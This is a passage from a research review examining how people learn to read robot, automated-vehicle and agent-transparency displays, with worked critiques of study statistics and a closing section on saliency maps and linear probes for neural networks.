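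People also get better at predicting a robot that has no display, which is why a sound test includes a group that practises without one. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Group | Correct predictions at the start | Correct predictions at the end | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the display | 55% | 85% | 30 points |
| Without the display | 50% | 70% | 20 points |

The part of the gain that comes from learning the display is the difference between the two gains:

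$$(85 - 55) - (70 - 50) = 10 \text{ points}$$

The other 20 points come from getting to know the robot. The final scores differ by 15 points, but five of those were there at the start and reflect what people could read at first sight, such as a red light.

This calculation needs a lot of data because it combines four uncertain figures. If each percentage had a standard error of three points and the errors were independent, the result would have a standard error of six points. The 10-point estimate would then have a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 22.

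Comparing people who have a display with people who never had one can underestimate how well the first group knows the display's code. People with a display may pay less attention to the robot's movements and so learn less about them. An experimenter can check for this by switching the display off for a few trials at the end. Suppose accuracy fell from 85% to 60%, while people who never had a display scored 70%. The display would have added 25 points, though the two groups differed by only 15. It would also have partly replaced knowledge of the machine, leaving its users worse off than the other group whenever it failed.

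### Light codes and body movements under water

Divers who work with a robot can't rely on speech, and a small screen is hard to read at a distance or from the side. Fulton, Edge and Sattar (2018), in *Robot Communication Via Motion*, compared two alternatives for the underwater robot Aqua. Each could convey 15 messages, such as "battery low", "follow me" and "danger nearby". One used combinations of steady or blinking coloured lights, and the other used movements of the whole robot, such as nodding for "yes" and rolling over slowly to show a malfunction.

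The 24 participants, mostly students, watched videos of both kinds of signal and said what they thought each one meant. An expert then scored every answer from 0 to 10. Three groups of eight people received different amounts of teaching immediately before the test:

| What people learned beforehand | More accurate | Faster answers |
|---|---|---|
| only that the robot would use lights or movements | movements (p = 0.011) | lights |
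| also the list of possible meanings | movements (p = 0.0009) | lights |
| the meaning of every signal, with a video of it | movements (p = 0.00009) | no significant difference |

The advantage of movements over lights seems to grow with teaching, since the p-values fall as teaching increases and the groups were equally large. This is plausible because many of the movements imitate a human gesture or point towards a place, whereas the light codes are largely arbitrary and people saw each one only briefly before the test. Lights did better for "danger nearby" and "malfunction", which Fulton and colleagues attribute to a lifetime of watching for flashing red lights.

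The comparison may have put the lights at a disadvantage, because the published list gives "ascend" and "descend" the same code, two steady yellow lights and a blinking green one. If that is not a misprint, even someone who had memorised the whole list would have had to guess between them. Lights did particularly badly on messages about space, which include these two.

The results are also less certain than they look. With eight people per group, a test that compared each person's average scores could not produce a z-value above about 3.4. Fulton and colleagues report values of up to 4.27 for accuracy and 5.03 for response time, so they must have treated every answer as independent, although each person gave 15 answers per system. They also call the difference in the first group significant, although it does not meet their stated threshold of 0.005, which may be a misprint for 0.05.

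The study is limited evidence that people can learn to read a display, because its tests compare lights with movements within each group but don't compare the groups with each other. The tests therefore don't establish how much the teaching improved people's reading of the lights. Participants also didn't have to predict what the robot would do.

### Cars that signal they will give way

Most research on repeated exposure concerns lights, text or symbols on the outside of an automated vehicle, usually called external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs). A pedestrian who wants to cross in front of a driverless car can't look for a nod or a wave from a driver, so the display is meant to show people outside the car whether it intends to stop.

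*Directional Light-based External Human-Machine Interface with Onboarding* (2026) describes the main choice designers face as one between text and lights. Text is easier to understand the first time people see it, and earlier experiments found that a direct message such as "WALK" was clearer than more ambiguous wording. But people have to know the language and be close enough to read the text, and a manufacturer could be liable for instructions its car gives. Lights don't require people to know a language, but people may have to learn what the lights mean.

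These experiments usually measure how soon people start to cross, rather than whether they predict the car's behaviour correctly. People might start sooner because they have learned what the light means, because they have noticed that the simulated cars always brake the same way, or because they have become bolder. Only the first involves learning to read the display, so these studies need a comparison with cars that have no signal.

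Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to interpret novel eHMI*, compared a new signal with a familiar one, testing 40 people in a simulator large enough to walk across a virtual road. Participants stood at the kerb while two cars approached, and could cross between them if they felt comfortable. The second car braked in half of the trials, and in half of those it also gave a signal. Twenty people saw the new signal, a slowly pulsing cyan band of light around the windscreen. The other 20 saw flashing headlights, which British drivers often use to let someone go first. Participants received no explanation of either signal.

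Each participant completed three blocks of 48 trials, with 12 signals in each block. The published times measure how long people took to start crossing in front of a braking car once the first car had passed. Averaging these times over all speeds and gaps between the cars shows how participants' timing changed.

| | First block | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light band off | 2.62 s | 2.60 s | 2.34 s |
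| Light band on | 2.58 s | 2.34 s | 2.07 s |
| **Time saved by the light band** | 0.04 s | 0.26 s | 0.27 s |
| Headlights not flashing | 3.29 s | 2.73 s | 2.46 s |
| Headlights flashing | 1.86 s | 1.84 s | 1.51 s |
| **Time saved by the headlights** | 1.43 s | 0.89 s | 0.95 s |

With the light band on, people started 0.51 seconds sooner in the third block than in the first. They also started 0.28 seconds sooner with the band off, so only 0.23 seconds of the improvement can be attributed to learning the signal. Almost all of this benefit had appeared by the second block, after people had seen the band at least 12 times.

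The same subtraction is misleading for the headlights. The time they saved fell by about half a second because people had become faster without the signal, not because they had forgotten what flashing headlights mean. They had probably learned how the simulated car braked. Lee and colleagues explain the decline in a similar way.

The evidence that people learned the light band is fairly weak. Lee and colleagues report that the two signals changed differently over the blocks (p = 0.017), but the decline for the headlights could account for much of that. They do not report a separate test of whether the benefit of the light band grew. When they looked at each of the 12 combinations of speed and gap, the light band saved a significant amount of time in only one, compared with six for the headlights. (The test statistic printed for the change over the blocks, 1.54, doesn't fit its p-value. A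 value of about 4.3 would fit both the p-value and the printed effect size, so the statistic is probably a misprint.)

However, the averages understate a signal's effect on people who wait for it. Many people started to cross when the second car was more than 42.5 metres away, before the signals came on at 38.5 metres. The signals could not have affected those crossings, but the averages include them.

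The headlights were also easier to see. In a final block, people pressed a button as soon as they noticed the signal, at an average distance of 31.3 metres for the headlights and 27.8 metres for the light band. A car braking from 30 miles per hour covers that difference in about 0.3 seconds, so visibility could explain roughly a third of the headlights' average advantage of 0.9 seconds. Familiarity is a good explanation for the rest, though the two signals also looked quite different.

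People in this experiment only had to learn that a light means the car will stop, because every car with the light band braked, while only a third of the cars without it braked. If people need about a dozen examples to start using one association like this, they would probably take far longer to learn an arbitrary code with eight or 27 states, unless someone explained it.

### What a short explanation adds

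Liu, Hirayama and Watanabe (2021) proposed that pedestrians would understand a car's intentions and predict its behaviour better if someone explained the rationale of its display. The 2026 experiment on directional lights compared such an explanation with unaided practice. The display, a cyan strip along the bottom of the windscreen, glowed faintly while the car drove on. When the car was giving way, one segment brightened and moved along the strip towards the side where the pedestrian stood.

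Thirty people wore virtual-reality headsets and pressed a button when they believed a car was giving way to them. Half of them had first watched a video of about three minutes explaining the car's display strip. Everyone encountered cars with and without the strip, and only some cars of each kind gave way. Each participant saw each combination eight times.

The display led people to press the button 0.48 seconds sooner if they had seen no explanation, and 1.35 seconds sooner if they had watched the video. The explanation therefore added 0.87 seconds to the benefit. The video made no significant difference to how quickly people responded to cars without a display, which suggests that it did not simply make them bolder.

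The exact size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had only 15 people. The statistical model also allowed for some people being faster overall, but not for the display helping some people more than others. This probably makes the 0.87-second estimate look more precise than it is.

It is harder to tell from this experiment whether people learned by practice alone. They pressed the button about 0.11 seconds sooner with each further trial, but the model used the same rate of improvement with and without the display. The results therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from learning to read the strip and how much came from getting used to the car, which braked in the same way every time it gave way.

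The evidence for gradual learning comes instead from ratings of safety and trust, which people gave on seven-point scales after each trial. For those who had watched the video, the display raised perceived safety by 1.14 points at the first encounter, and the effect stayed about the same. For those without an explanation, the display made no significant difference in the first two trials, but its effect became significant in the third and grew until the eighth. Ratings of trust followed the same pattern.

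However, the published model suggests that the growing difference in safety ratings is only partly due to the display becoming clearer. These are its estimates for people without an explanation:

| Car | Change in perceived safety per trial |
|---|---|
| Without the display | −0.13 |
| With the display | +0.08 |
| Difference between them | +0.21 |

About 60% of the growing difference comes from people feeling less safe in front of the car without a display. They may have come to expect the light and felt uneasy when it was missing. If so, they had noticed that the light meant something, but this is a less attractive result than a steady rise in confidence. It also suggests that putting displays on some cars could make people more wary of the others.

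The findings on how quickly people learned are as follows:

| Signal | Did people know its meaning? | When it had an effect | When the effect levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulsing light band | no | after about 12 displays | by the second block of 12 |
| Flashing headlights | not explained, but familiar from traffic | in the first block | no growth after the first block |
| Directional strip, with video | yes | at the first encounter | stable from the start, judging by ratings |
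| Directional strip, without video | no | at the third encounter, judging by ratings | still growing at the eighth |

The last row comes from a model that fits a straight line to the ratings, so it can't show whether people would have kept improving or levelled off after eight encounters. The figures of three encounters and 12 don't necessarily conflict, since people may report that a light reassures them before they are willing to step into the road because of it. Participants in the headset experiment had to judge every car's intention and rate it afterwards, which probably made them pay more attention to the strip.

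### Delay, transfer, age and culture

None of these three experiments measured how well people remember a display after a delay. Fulton and colleagues tested people immediately after teaching them, the simulator study lasted an hour and a half, and the headset study lasted no more than an hour with a five-minute break. A visitor who learns a hospital robot's code in one afternoon might forget most of it by the next appointment.

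Studies with several sessions are better suited to this question. Faas, Kao and Baumann (2020), in *A Longitudinal Video Study on Communicating Status and Intent for Self-Driving Vehicle*, used videos over three sessions. *Pedestrians' Crossing Decisions While Interacting with Automated Vehicles* reports a study in which 21 people took part in three sessions with two display designs in a controlled outdoor setting. It notes that researchers have not yet studied long-term exposure intensively. To measure retention, researchers should compare the last trials of one session with the first trials of the next. A better average in each session would not show how much people retained, because they could forget half of what they had learned each time and still end every session better than the one before.

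The responses to flashing headlights provide some indirect evidence that people retain a convention they meet in daily traffic and transfer it to a new vehicle. The participants had lived in Britain for more than 20 years on average, and they responded to the signal on an unfamiliar car from the first block onwards. But this is little evidence that people would retain or transfer a code they had practised for an hour in a laboratory.

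None of these experiments directly tested whether people who have learned one vehicle display can read it on a different vehicle or learn a second display more quickly. Lee and colleagues gave each person only one kind of signal so that learning could not carry over between signals. In the study of personal codes for robot sounds, people did improve with a second robot, but the study had no control group.

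Learning can also fail to carry over to a new situation, even when the display is the same. Someone who has learned that slowing plus a light means "you can go" might misjudge a car that is slowing for a queue ahead rather than for them. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, compared these two reasons for slowing, using the same light band and flashing headlights. This is close to the strongest test of reading described earlier, because pedestrians need to know what the signal means for them, not only that it tends to appear on cars that slow down.

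If manufacturers agreed on one design, it would matter less whether people who learn one display can read another. Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026), in *eHMI for All*, found that a single design improved perceived safety, trust and usefulness for pedestrians, drivers and cyclists. That is encouraging for a common standard, but these ratings don't measure whether someone who learned the display as a pedestrian could read it as a cyclist.

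Most participants in the learning experiments were young, with an average age of 22 in the underwater study and about 28 in the two experiments with cars. *Crossing in the dark* (Lee, Madigan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared people aged 18 to 35 with people aged 64 to 77, again using the pulsing light band. Both groups started to cross sooner with the display, but they interpreted and used it differently. Among people who waited for the car to slow down, the older ones waited longer, until the braking was more obvious. A trial in which the display failed mainly affected the younger group. These results show that age affects how people use the display, but they don't show whether it affects how quickly people learn.

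No experiment described here compared learning between cultures. Most participants in the headset study were familiar with Dutch traffic, and Lee and colleagues matched their groups by how long people had lived in Britain. There is good reason to expect cultural differences in how people read flashing headlights. Even in Britain, flashing them to mean "you go first" is an informal custom, and the official rules allow drivers to do it only to alert others to their presence. People in a country without this custom might have to learn the signal from scratch, as participants did with the light band.

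### Whether pedestrians need a display at all

Some researchers doubt that these displays are worth learning, since people can already tell that a car is going to stop when it slows down. In the simulator, everyone eventually crossed in front of the braking cars, with or without a signal. Without a signal, most people crossed either while the car was still far away or once it had almost stopped, and the light band barely changed this pattern. Most people therefore seemed to decide by the car's distance and speed.

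Supporters reply that people are poor at noticing small changes in speed, especially from a distance. A display can show the car's intention as soon as it starts to brake, or even earlier, while a pedestrian without one has to watch for a while before the braking becomes obvious. People saved about a second with the flashing headlights, or with the directional strip after the video, which supports this argument.

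Both sides can be right, because the value of a display depends on what the movement has already revealed. In the terms used earlier for information, let $S$ be whether the car will stop, $M$ its movement so far and $D$ the display. The display adds

$$I(S;D \mid M) = H(S \mid M) - H(S \mid M, D)$$

When a car has just begun to brake gently, its movement leaves a lot of uncertainty about what it will do, and a display can remove most of it. Once the car has nearly stopped, little uncertainty remains, so even a perfect display adds almost nothing. Lee and colleagues describe a test-track study by Dey and colleagues that fits this account. The display affected people's willingness to cross when a car braked early or gently, but not when it braked hard or kept its speed.

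This makes a display on a car mainly a way to save time, which doesn't necessarily make crossing safer. *Learning a Simple Directional eHMI* (2026), a shorter paper on the headset experiment, warns against treating earlier crossing as safer, since the road was otherwise empty and the braking always followed the same pattern. It also describes vehicle movement as a primary cue that a display should complement rather than replace. In the simulator, the flashing headlights made people start about a second sooner, yet their average safety rating was almost the same with the signal (3.38 out of 4) as without it (3.36). A pedestrian who has learned to rely on a light may also follow it when it is wrong.

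A display is probably most useful where a machine's movement is ambiguous or absent, such as when a car creeps forward in slow traffic, or stops where several people are waiting and it is unclear whom it stopped for. The motionless robot in the hospital corridor is an extreme example. Learning its display would help people more than learning a car's, but they would also have to learn more, since a light that means "I will stop" cannot show whether the robot is waiting, computing or broken.

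## Experiments with operators who supervise autonomous systems

An operator who supervises machines from a control room can study a display for minutes, while a pedestrian has a few seconds to read a light on a car. The operator also knows in advance what the display's parts mean and has to decide when to overrule the software. If a hospital had twenty delivery robots, for example, a technician at a desk might see that three had stopped and have to choose which to visit first.

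Most of the experiments described here come from research on "agent transparency", much of it military. An agent in this sense is software that selects actions or plans by itself, and it is transparent if operators can tell what it is doing, why, and with what likely result. The participants were rarely trained operators. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) explains that researchers on two of the main US projects tested university participants and simplified the displays to suit their inexperience.

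### What an operator needs to know

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is happening around them and what will happen next. The engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels in 1995. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) illustrates the levels with a fighter pilot who perceives three enemy aircraft, comprehends from their positions what they are trying to do, and projects how likely they are to attack.

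The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model applies the same division to what a display shows about an agent. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes the model. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and plans. Level 2 covers its reasons and the constraints it has considered, and Level 3 covers the outcomes it predicts and how uncertain they are. Intentions, as the term was used earlier, belong to Level 1.

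The model's developers suggested that an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its predicted result, without the reasons. Bhaskara pointed out in 2017 that nobody had tested this. The main experiments added the levels in order (1, then 1 and 2, then all three), so they can't show whether predictions would have helped without the reasons.

### How two military displays drew the levels

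The Autonomous Squad Member is a simulated robot that carries supplies for a group of soldiers and decides for itself when to move on, go around an obstacle or seek cover. Soldiers who may come under fire have little time to look at a screen, so the robot's display mainly uses icons they can read at a glance.

IMPACT is a planning system for air, ground and sea vehicles that protect a coastal base. Its software recommends plan A and offers plan B, a slightly worse alternative. In the experiments, the operator had about two minutes to choose between them. The table describes the second version of each display.

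| Information | Autonomous Squad Member | IMPACT |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: goals and plans | an icon for the current goal, with the robot's position and resources | a map of each plan with its vehicles |
| Level 2: reasons | an icon for the strongest "motivator", such as saving time | four columns (time, coverage, fuel, capability), with the most important on the left and widest |
| Level 3: predicted outcomes | one to three red blocks beside a resource that the robot expects to use up | a circle for each plan, higher in a column if the plan should do better there |
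| Uncertainty | half-transparent blocks, and half-transparent areas around hazards | hollow circles, faint vehicles and yellow text that gives the cause |

One solid and one half-transparent block beside a battery meant that the robot would certainly lose one level of energy and might lose a second. Cha and colleagues cite some support for drawing uncertainty this way. In an experiment by Finger and Bisantz (2002), people judged whether a symbol stood for something hostile (a skull) or friendly (a dove), and the symbol became less distinct as the classification became less certain. They did better with the degraded symbol alone than with the degraded symbol and a numerical probability.

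### Accepting and rejecting a plan

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the first IMPACT display, which used a pie chart to show how much weight the software gave each factor. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the software made a wrong recommendation because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's latest priorities. Participants received that information in messages, so they could in principle catch the error.

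Bhaskara gives the rates for the two more detailed displays and the gains over the simplest one, from which the rest of this table follows:

| Display | Correct recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertain outcomes | 89% | 81% | 86% |

People who saw only the plans did little better than an operator who accepted every recommendation, who would have been right 62.5% of the time. Seeing the reasons for a plan helped people accept good plans and reject bad ones. Information about uncertainty helped almost entirely with rejecting bad plans. People did not reject more of the good plans when they had this information, so it had not simply made them more suspicious.

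Cha and colleagues later wrote that this last step had a minimal effect on performance. That is true of the acceptances, but Bhaskara reports that the 14-point rise in correct rejections was significant. Rejections matter at least as much for a supervisor, because an operator who never overrules the software adds nothing to it. The percentages are rough, since each person faced only three wrong recommendations per display.

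Neither response time nor workload rose with the amount of information. This was encouraging, because Helldin and colleagues had found in 2014 that information about a classifier's accuracy and uncertainty helped people make better decisions but slowed them down and increased their workload.

The second IMPACT experiment separated predictions from uncertainty and put the two plans side by side in the same columns. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) report on this line of work in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*. According to Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, participants again performed best with the most information, but this time they took significantly longer to decide. The side-by-side layout can't explain the advantage of showing uncertainty, because every condition used it. But the hollow circles came with a written explanation such as "It is uncertain how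 long the search will take", so the benefit may have come from the text instead of the circles.

### Reading the agent or solving the task

Participants could have produced the IMPACT results without reading the agent at all. The reasons on the screen included facts about the vehicles, such as which drone was the fastest. A participant could have combined these facts with the commander's messages and worked out the better plan alone, without considering how the software had reached its recommendation.

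In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues used a simulated task with uninhabited vehicles and varied separately whether participants received a recommendation and whether the amount of additional information was medium or high. The additional information improved participants' decisions only when a recommendation came with it. The researchers had expected it to help most when there was no recommendation, and participants did seem to examine it more closely then.

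This result suggests that people use the information to check a proposal. If such displays helped only by supplying useful facts, they should also have helped people who had to decide without advice. But checking a proposed answer may simply be easier than finding one, so the result doesn't prove that participants understood how the software worked.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports a different pattern from the first IMPACT experiment. With high rather than medium transparency, people accepted correct advice more often, decided faster and reported less workload, but did not reject wrong advice more often. The researchers attribute the faster decisions and lower workload to their use of icons and graphics, where other studies relied mostly on text. That would also help explain why people took longer with IMPACT's written explanations.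 But the tasks differed in other ways too, so this explanation needs a direct test that shows the same information once as text and once as images.

Operators most need to act quickly when something is already going wrong. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, includes evidence that more transparent displays led people to respond faster to system faults and to start evasive manoeuvres sooner when a drone was in danger.

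### Understanding a robot at a glance

The experiments with the Autonomous Squad Member measured participants' knowledge rather than their decisions. In the second, by Selkowitz and colleagues, participants watched a virtual environment for threats while monitoring the robot's display. When the robot met an obstacle, the researchers paused the simulation and asked participants about its status, reasons and predicted outcomes. Each participant used four displays, which ranged from showing only Level 1 information to showing all three levels and uncertainty.

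Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report that people's knowledge of the robot's status was similar with all four displays. People answered questions about the future better when the screen showed predicted outcomes than when it showed Level 1 alone or Levels 1 and 2. This improvement is less impressive because an icon showed them much of the answer, which made the task closer to naming a state than to predicting behaviour.

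Answers about the robot's reasons were also better when the display included predictions, even though the icon for the reason was the same either way. Perhaps it is easier to see why a robot is saving its battery if the display also shows that the battery is about to run low. The choice of display accounted for only 6% or 7% of the variation in answers.

Displaying uncertainty as well brought no further benefit. Cha and colleagues write that it seemed to cancel the gains from the other information, because the display with uncertainty did not score significantly higher than the simpler ones. But it also did not score significantly lower than the display without uncertainty, so the results are compatible with a small loss, no effect or a small gain.

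The other two experiments with this robot found even less:

| Experiment | What the researchers compared | Situation awareness | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Level 1, Levels 1 and 2, or all three with uncertainty, in separate groups | no major differences | trust highest with Levels 1 and 2, no major difference in workload |
| Third | icons alone, or with a second row of icons for the underlying logic | no difference in knowledge of status or reasons | no difference in performance or workload |

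Cha and colleagues note that the third experiment took very little effort, which probably left little room for a better display to help.

They also propose that showing uncertainty helps when an operator has time to plan, as with IMPACT, but not when a soldier has to understand a robot at a glance. This is plausible, but the two projects differed in their tasks, displays and measures as well as in time pressure. One could test this by giving IMPACT's participants ten seconds to choose a plan instead of two minutes. If the benefit of showing uncertainty disappeared, time pressure would be a good explanation for the difference.

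### A reason that helped and a detail that did not

The clearest harm from additional information appeared in experiments with RoboLeader, software that suggested route changes to a person guiding a convoy of vehicles. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) investigated in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* whether explanations reduce complacency, the tendency to accept what software suggests without checking it. Participants also had to look for threats and answer messages from their commanders. RoboLeader announced its suggestions in one of three ways:

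| Announcement | Effect in the first experiment |
|---|---|
| a change of route | baseline |
| a change of route because of dense fog | significantly fewer wrong suggestions accepted |
| a change of route because of dense fog, reported one hour ago | no significant improvement on the baseline |

The age of the report matters because fog may have cleared after an hour. But participants had no good way to judge whether it had, and Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues suspect that the detail was too ambiguous to use. The age also reflects the quality of one piece of data rather than how the software weighed it, so calling this announcement the most transparent of the three is slightly misleading. The experiment shows that one unexplained number can undo the benefit of giving a reason, but not that people had received too much information in general. The announcements were text, so the results may not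 apply to images.

Trust ratings again did not match performance. Bhaskara reports that people trusted RoboLeader significantly less when it gave only the reason than when it also gave the age of the report, although they made better decisions with the reason alone.

In a second experiment, participants could see information about both the old route and the new one, and RoboLeader's reasons made less difference overall. People who described themselves as prone to complacency did worse than others when RoboLeader gave reasons, but not when it gave none. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues conclude that the reasons hurt this group more than they helped anyone. Someone inclined to agree may take a reason to mean that the software has already done the checking.

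Bhaskara also describes an earlier pair of experiments in which people chose routes for a team of soldiers. In the second, they used less fuel when the display gave reasons for its route information than when it showed only the basic routes. With a graph of predicted consequences, they used more fuel than with the reasons, but still less than with the basic display. Battery use did not follow this pattern, and the first experiment found no difference in resource use. The increase in fuel use with the graph could therefore be due to chance, since the experiments compared several measures.

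If extra information helps some operators and hinders others, one solution is to let them choose how much they see. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) examines this option using a task in which 73 students each chose the better of two vehicles for 150 missions. The researchers set the sample size of their first experiment by assuming an effect of 0.43 standard deviations, estimated from their earlier comparisons of low and high transparency. If individual changes in accuracy follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means about two people in three do better with more information and one in three does worse.

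Giving people a choice would help if those in the second group knew they belonged to it. The RoboLeader results give some reason to doubt that they would, because an operator who readily agrees with software may also be the least likely to ask for its reasons or to notice that the reasons aren't helping.

### Experts with three weeks of practice

IMPACT's participants used a simulated agent, and the researchers made sure that the information explaining its recommendations was accurate. The software on a real machine can contain unplanned errors. *A User Interface for Sense-making of the Reasoning Process while Interacting with Robots* (Wang, Deigmoeller and colleagues, 2023) describes a display for finding such errors. Five robotics experts used it for three weeks in their daily work on a simulated household robot.

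The robot's software stores everyday knowledge as a network of linked concepts. When a user types a question, the display shows each step of the search for an answer, and the user can open a step to see which links the software followed. The link from "juice" to "drink", for example, explains why the robot offers juice to someone who wants a drink.

One expert asked the robot where to find something to eat, and it answered that there was a fork on the dining table. He traced the answer back through the display, found a link between "fork" and "eat", and deleted it. The robot no longer offered the fork as food. Another expert asked where a key was after the robot had moved it, and got two locations. Using the map and further questions, he found that the software had created a second key.

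The experts used the display to identify which part of the software had caused the behaviour, which is more demanding than naming a state. But they already knew that the answers were wrong, since a fork is obviously not food. These cases therefore show that the display helped to locate errors, but they don't show whether it would help to detect them. A supervisor of twenty robots would often need help noticing that an error had occurred.

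Wang and colleagues collected comments but did not compare the experts with people who used ordinary programming tools. The comments suggest that showing more detail does not always help, even when people know a system well. When a step returned many concepts, the network looked chaotic and the experts had to drag its parts into place by hand. They asked for layers that followed the hierarchy of concepts, rather than for less information.

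### Drawing the limits instead of the variables

All the displays described so far show something the software has computed, such as a goal or a prediction. Ecological interface design, which Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed for complex industrial systems, shows the current situation against the limits within which the system can work safely. The designer derives these limits from what the physical process and the task allow.

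Cha and colleagues describe a display, designed by Fuchs, Borst and others in 2014, for people who supervise a swarm of drones. It shows how much charge a drone has left, as an ordinary gauge does, and also shows on the map which part of the area the drone can still cover. Yellow marks places the drone could reach without being able to return to base, and red marks places it could not reach.

Suppose a drone has enough charge to fly 20 kilometres. It can safely reach a point on its route if

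$$r + h \leq 20$$

where $r$ is the distance along the route to that point and $h$ is the distance from there back to base, both in kilometres. On a straight route away from base, the two distances are equal, so the yellow part begins after 10 kilometres and the red part after 20. If the route curves back so that the drone is only 6 kilometres from base after flying 14, it can safely go that far. An operator with only a gauge would have to work this out for every drone, whereas here the answer is visible on the map.

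The approach should be particularly useful for faults that the designers did not foresee. A display of labelled states can show only the states on its list, but physical limits apply whatever goes wrong. If more liquid flows into a tank than out of it and the level does not rise, there must be a leak or a faulty sensor, even if the designers made no icon for either. A display that draws inflow, outflow and level together can make the contradiction visible. The fault also lay in the relation between values in the earlier experiment, where students detected failures faster from the shape of a polygon than from separate bars.

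The evidence that operators handle faults better when a display draws the system's limits comes mainly from industry. Cha and colleagues cite a study by Jamieson (2007), who compared an ecological display for a petrochemical process with the existing one. People who used the ecological display performed better overall and diagnosed faults better. The new display also grouped its information differently and added information about the task, so the comparison supports the design as a whole but can't isolate the benefit of drawing limits. The results also may not transfer to robots, because the laws that govern a chemical process are well known, while nobody can write down an equally complete set of limits for a hospital corridor full of people.

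Cha and colleagues also say that the Autonomous Squad Member's icons follow ecological principles. This is a loose use of the term, because an icon for a goal or a motivator shows what the software has selected rather than what is possible. The red blocks fit the term better, but they show an expected loss without marking the point at which the robot could no longer finish its mission.

When a machine chooses its own actions, a display of its limits leaves out what it is trying to do. A drone can search the wrong valley while staying well within its battery range, and its operator would need to see its current goal to notice.

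## Experiments with displays of what a neural network computes

A screen can show an operator a drone's current goal because a programmer created a named variable for it. A neural network that has learned its behaviour from examples or rewards has no such variables. For example, one layer of the language model LLaMa2Chat-13B represents each piece of text as 5,120 numbers, and nobody decided what any of them should mean. These numbers, called activations, are hard to label individually because a network can represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons.

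Van der Vyver and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with Ada. Their clustering method could sort activations into groups too, but somebody would still have to work out what each group meant. Most displays of neural networks therefore start from something that already has a name. A saliency map shows how much each object in the input affects the output, and a probe reads a chosen concept, such as the age of a chatbot's user, from the activations.

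### Hiding one object at a time

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, made saliency maps for a network that had learned to play the video game Ms. Pacman. For every move $a$ available on a screen $s$, the network computes a value $Q(s,a)$. This estimates how many points the agent will collect from then on, with distant points counting for less. The agent makes the move with the highest value. The map takes four steps:

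1. Software finds the objects on the screen by comparing it with stored pictures.
2. It paints over one object $O$ in the background colour, which gives a new screen $s_O$.
3. The network computes the value of the same move again, and the software subtracts it from the original value: $w_O = Q(s,a) - Q(s_O,a)$.
4. The software repeats this for every object and shades each one according to its result.

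A positive result means the object raises the expected score, and a negative result means the object lowers it. Earlier maps did something similar for single pixels, but the pixel map in Iyer and colleagues' example marks only a vague region.

Even an accurate map of this kind can mislead someone who wants to know why the agent moved as it did. In this invented example, Pacman can go right or left:

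| Screen | Value of right | Value of left | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| complete | 10 | 9 | right |
| cherry hidden | 7 | 6 | right |
| ghost hidden | 10 | 12 | left |

The map for "right" gives the cherry a score of 3 and the ghost 0. But the cherry adds equally to the appeal of both moves, so it doesn't affect the choice, and Pacman goes right only because of the ghost. An observer would need to see how much each object makes one move more attractive than the other. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) also recommends using saliency maps to explore an agent's behaviour rather than to explain it.

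### Turning activations into a score

A probe calculates a score $s$ from a list of activations $h$:

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and then adds a constant $b$. The weights have to come from examples whose meaning people already know. Researchers can train a simple classifier on these examples, or they can average the activations for two opposite kinds of text and subtract one average from the other, which gives a direction from one kind to the other.

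Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (5, 5) for warm replies and (2, 1) for cold ones. The difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the weights (0.6, 0.8).

| Reply | Activations | Score with $b = 0$ | Score with $b = -4.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| average warm reply | (5, 5) | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| average cold reply | (2, 1) | 2.0 | −2.5 |
| new reply | (3, 2) | 3.4 | −1.1 |

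The constant matters if the display labels positive and negative scores differently. Without it, the display would label even the average cold reply "warm". With $b = -4.5$, zero lies halfway between the two averages, and the new reply counts as fairly cold. A display can also turn the score into a percentage with the function $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which gives the new reply a 25% chance of being warm.

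A probe can be accurate without showing what causes the network's behaviour. The score shows that the activations resemble those of warm or cold replies, but the network may not use this pattern when it produces its next word. To find out, researchers have to change the activations along the direction and see whether the output changes.

### Predicting Pacman's next move

Iyer and colleagues tested their maps on 40 people. In the first task, participants watched 20 clips, each followed by three saliency maps, and judged whether the maps came from that clip. Half the maps did, and the others came from a clip in which Pacman was in the same part of the maze but moved differently. This task properly tests whether people notice a mismatch between display and behaviour, which the Ada papers do not.

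Participants were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. This is much less impressive than the claim that observers of Ada saw "immediately" when its patterns didn't fit, but it is more believable because these mismatches were subtle.

Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second. (The printed p-value is 0.04, but the test statistic corresponds to about 0.004.) The improvement may well be due to learning, but everyone seems to have seen the clips in the same order, so the later ones may just have been easier.

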